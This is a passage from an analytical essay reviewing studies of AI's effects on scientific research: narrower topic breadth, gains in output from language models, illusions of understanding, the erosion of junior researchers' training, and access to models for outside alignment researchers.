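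To measure breadth, they used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how widely each batch spread across the space. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so researchers seemed to gather around a popular result while engaging less with each other's work.

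Scientists who use AI methods move to subjects where data already exist, and the main reason seems to be that these methods need plenty of data. Hao and colleagues found almost no link between AI use and a topic's original impact or funding priority.

The study does not establish that science as a whole now covers 4.63% less ground, because it compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Papers that share any specialised method might cluster to some extent. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. More productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, although AI users' advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers.

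In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), Ding, Lawson and Shapira study over a million papers and reach a more favourable result. They count a paper as creative if it is novel and widely cited, and find that AI papers are 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best at combining old ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new concepts.

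The two findings are compatible, because a thousand papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still all be about the same few data-rich subjects. Both studies mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Ding, Lawson and Shapira include only papers with a ten-year citation score, which probably leaves out most work done with language models.

### Language models and the quality of papers

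In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the use of language models in 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a model had helped to write it. They then compared authors' output before and after their first such paper with the output of similar authors who had none. Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (a biology archive) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science).

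Some of that increase may be an artefact. Someone who writes many papers in a year is more likely to have one flagged, so a busy period could make them look like an adopter even if the model did not make them more productive. The researchers acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity.

They also found that polished writing had stopped being a sign of good work. Among papers written without a model, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with one, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Reviewers who used to skim for signs of careful work now have to examine the methods, which takes longer.

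Evidence from citations suggests greater breadth, in contrast to the study of natural science. After adopting a language model, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and they cited newer and slightly less famous papers. But researchers who read more widely don't necessarily work on a wider range of problems. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study that found correlations above 0.8 between the errors that models from four companies made in chemistry and physics answers. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than a researcher expects.

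Neither of the two largest studies covers much alignment research, because one leaves out computer science and mathematics and the other leaves out the core fields of AI. If the same mechanism operates in alignment, benchmarks would probably have the role that data have in biology. Agents can work fastest on failures that already have a score, so researchers who want quick results would choose those failures. Research on scheming, which is hard to score, would then get a smaller share of attention even if the total amount of it grew. This would happen even if nobody preferred the easier problems, as long as those problems produced more papers.

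### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could give scientists an illusion of understanding. As Castellacci and colleagues summarise the argument, a researcher who struggles with an analysis discovers what they don't know. If AI removes the struggle, they stop noticing the gaps in their knowledge and may feel they understand a subject better than they do.

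A researcher who builds a lie detector by hand may find that it responds to nervous wording instead of lies. If an agent builds the detector and reports 95% accuracy, the researcher may believe they know how it works without having had a reason to check.

Later data fit parts of this warning but do not test its main claim, because neither study measured how well scientists understood their subjects or how well they thought they did. The narrower range of AI papers is consistent with a community that has mistaken what it can easily study for what is worth studying, but a shortage of data elsewhere would produce the same pattern. The wider range of citations counts against a simple version of the warning, in which AI only leads people back to familiar work.

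The clearest evidence comes from students. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learned to program with or without a language model. On average, the two groups learned equally well. But students who had the model write solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it.

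An alignment laboratory could test this warning. It would ask researchers who had run a project by hand and researchers who had supervised agents to predict how their method would perform on a new model, and to state how confident they were. If those who had supervised agents were as confident as the others but more often wrong, that would be good evidence of an illusion.

### Learning judgement without the routine work

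Students will eventually have to judge agents' work, but most researchers learn judgement by first doing routine tasks, which are the tasks agents do best. Hao and colleagues examined author contribution statements in natural-science papers and found that junior scientists mainly ran experiments and analysed data, then took on more of the thinking and writing as they gained experience.

Castellacci and colleagues call the danger *capacity depletion*, in which AI takes over the tasks through which people learn to do research. The usual reply is that people had the same worry about calculators and statistical software, which did not destroy mathematical reasoning. Castellacci and colleagues think the comparison may fail because a calculator automates one narrow procedure, whereas a language model can take over writing, analysis and forming hypotheses, which make up most of a doctoral student's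 training.

AI may leave fewer places for beginners in research but improve the prospects of those who get one. Natural-science teams that used AI had 1.99 junior members on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams. But juniors who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, and Hao and colleagues estimate that they did so 1.37 years sooner.

The faster promotion may partly result from the study defining a leader as the last author on a paper. AI teams averaged about 5.6 people and other teams about 6.9, so if last authorship were assigned at random, each person's chance of getting it would be 18% in an AI team and 14% in another. Becoming a leader sooner also doesn't show that someone has better judgement.

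These studies followed programming students and natural scientists, not people entering alignment research. Fellowship programmes, which give newcomers a few months of supervised work, would be a good place to study that group. A programme could have some fellows run their first experiments by hand and others start with agents, then give everyone the same flawed paper to review. The number of faults each group found would be a better measure than how many papers it published.

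Until there is such evidence, a supervisor could draw on Lehmann and colleagues' result by having the newcomer write down, before an agent trains a model to lie less, what they expect to happen and why. Afterwards, the newcomer would have to explain any surprises. The agent could answer questions but not supply the explanation. This is slower than letting the agent finish the project, and a fellow with three months to produce a paper has good reason to skip it.

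A loss of training would take years to show because today's reviewers trained before agents existed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* illustrates the delay with a field that loses a tenth of its capacity to check work in each period. After three periods with no new reviewers, 73% of that capacity remains, so the field would have to start with 37% more than it will need at the end. The loss rate is made up, but the example shows why a field can't wait for a shortage of reviewers before training more.

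### Who can pay, and who can check

Agents make some research cheaper and could let more people do it. The language model for all ten of Chen and colleagues' main searches would cost at most $9,600, at roughly $4 an hour for each agent, plus the cost of the graphics processors. A small university group could probably afford that, and it would cost less than employing people to try as many ideas.

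Language models also help people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose by between 43.0% and 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, depending on the archive. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the rise was between 23.7% and 46.2%. Name and location are only a rough guide to whether someone is a native English speaker.

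More output may not bring more recognition, though. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors can no longer judge papers by their prose, they may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation, not an observed result, in which early AI users benefited, but acceptance rates then fell for everyone as submissions rose, and junior staff at less prestigious universities lost the most.

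In alignment research, money matters less than access to models. Anyone can download the small models used in Anthropic's two experiments, but the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align is not sold to the public, and the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 used Anthropic's own training system. The small-model results are therefore the easiest for outsiders to check, although they matter least to the safety of commercial models.

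Publishing the paper and its code would not fix this. Mo would rely on records of the agents' work, but outsiders can use these only if a company releases them. A company could also let an outside team run its own tests on the internal model, under an agreement that keeps the model secret but not the results.

People disagree about whether researchers outside the laboratories will take part in the research. In a discussion of LessWrong's rules, a moderator gave a more than 80% chance that laboratories will be the first to largely automate useful alignment research, so he worried little about discouraging others. A reader replied that academics outside the laboratories were already automating papers in other fields, and that alignment needed their help. If the moderator is right, the first people able to judge how well automated alignment research works will be employees of the companies that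 sell the agents.
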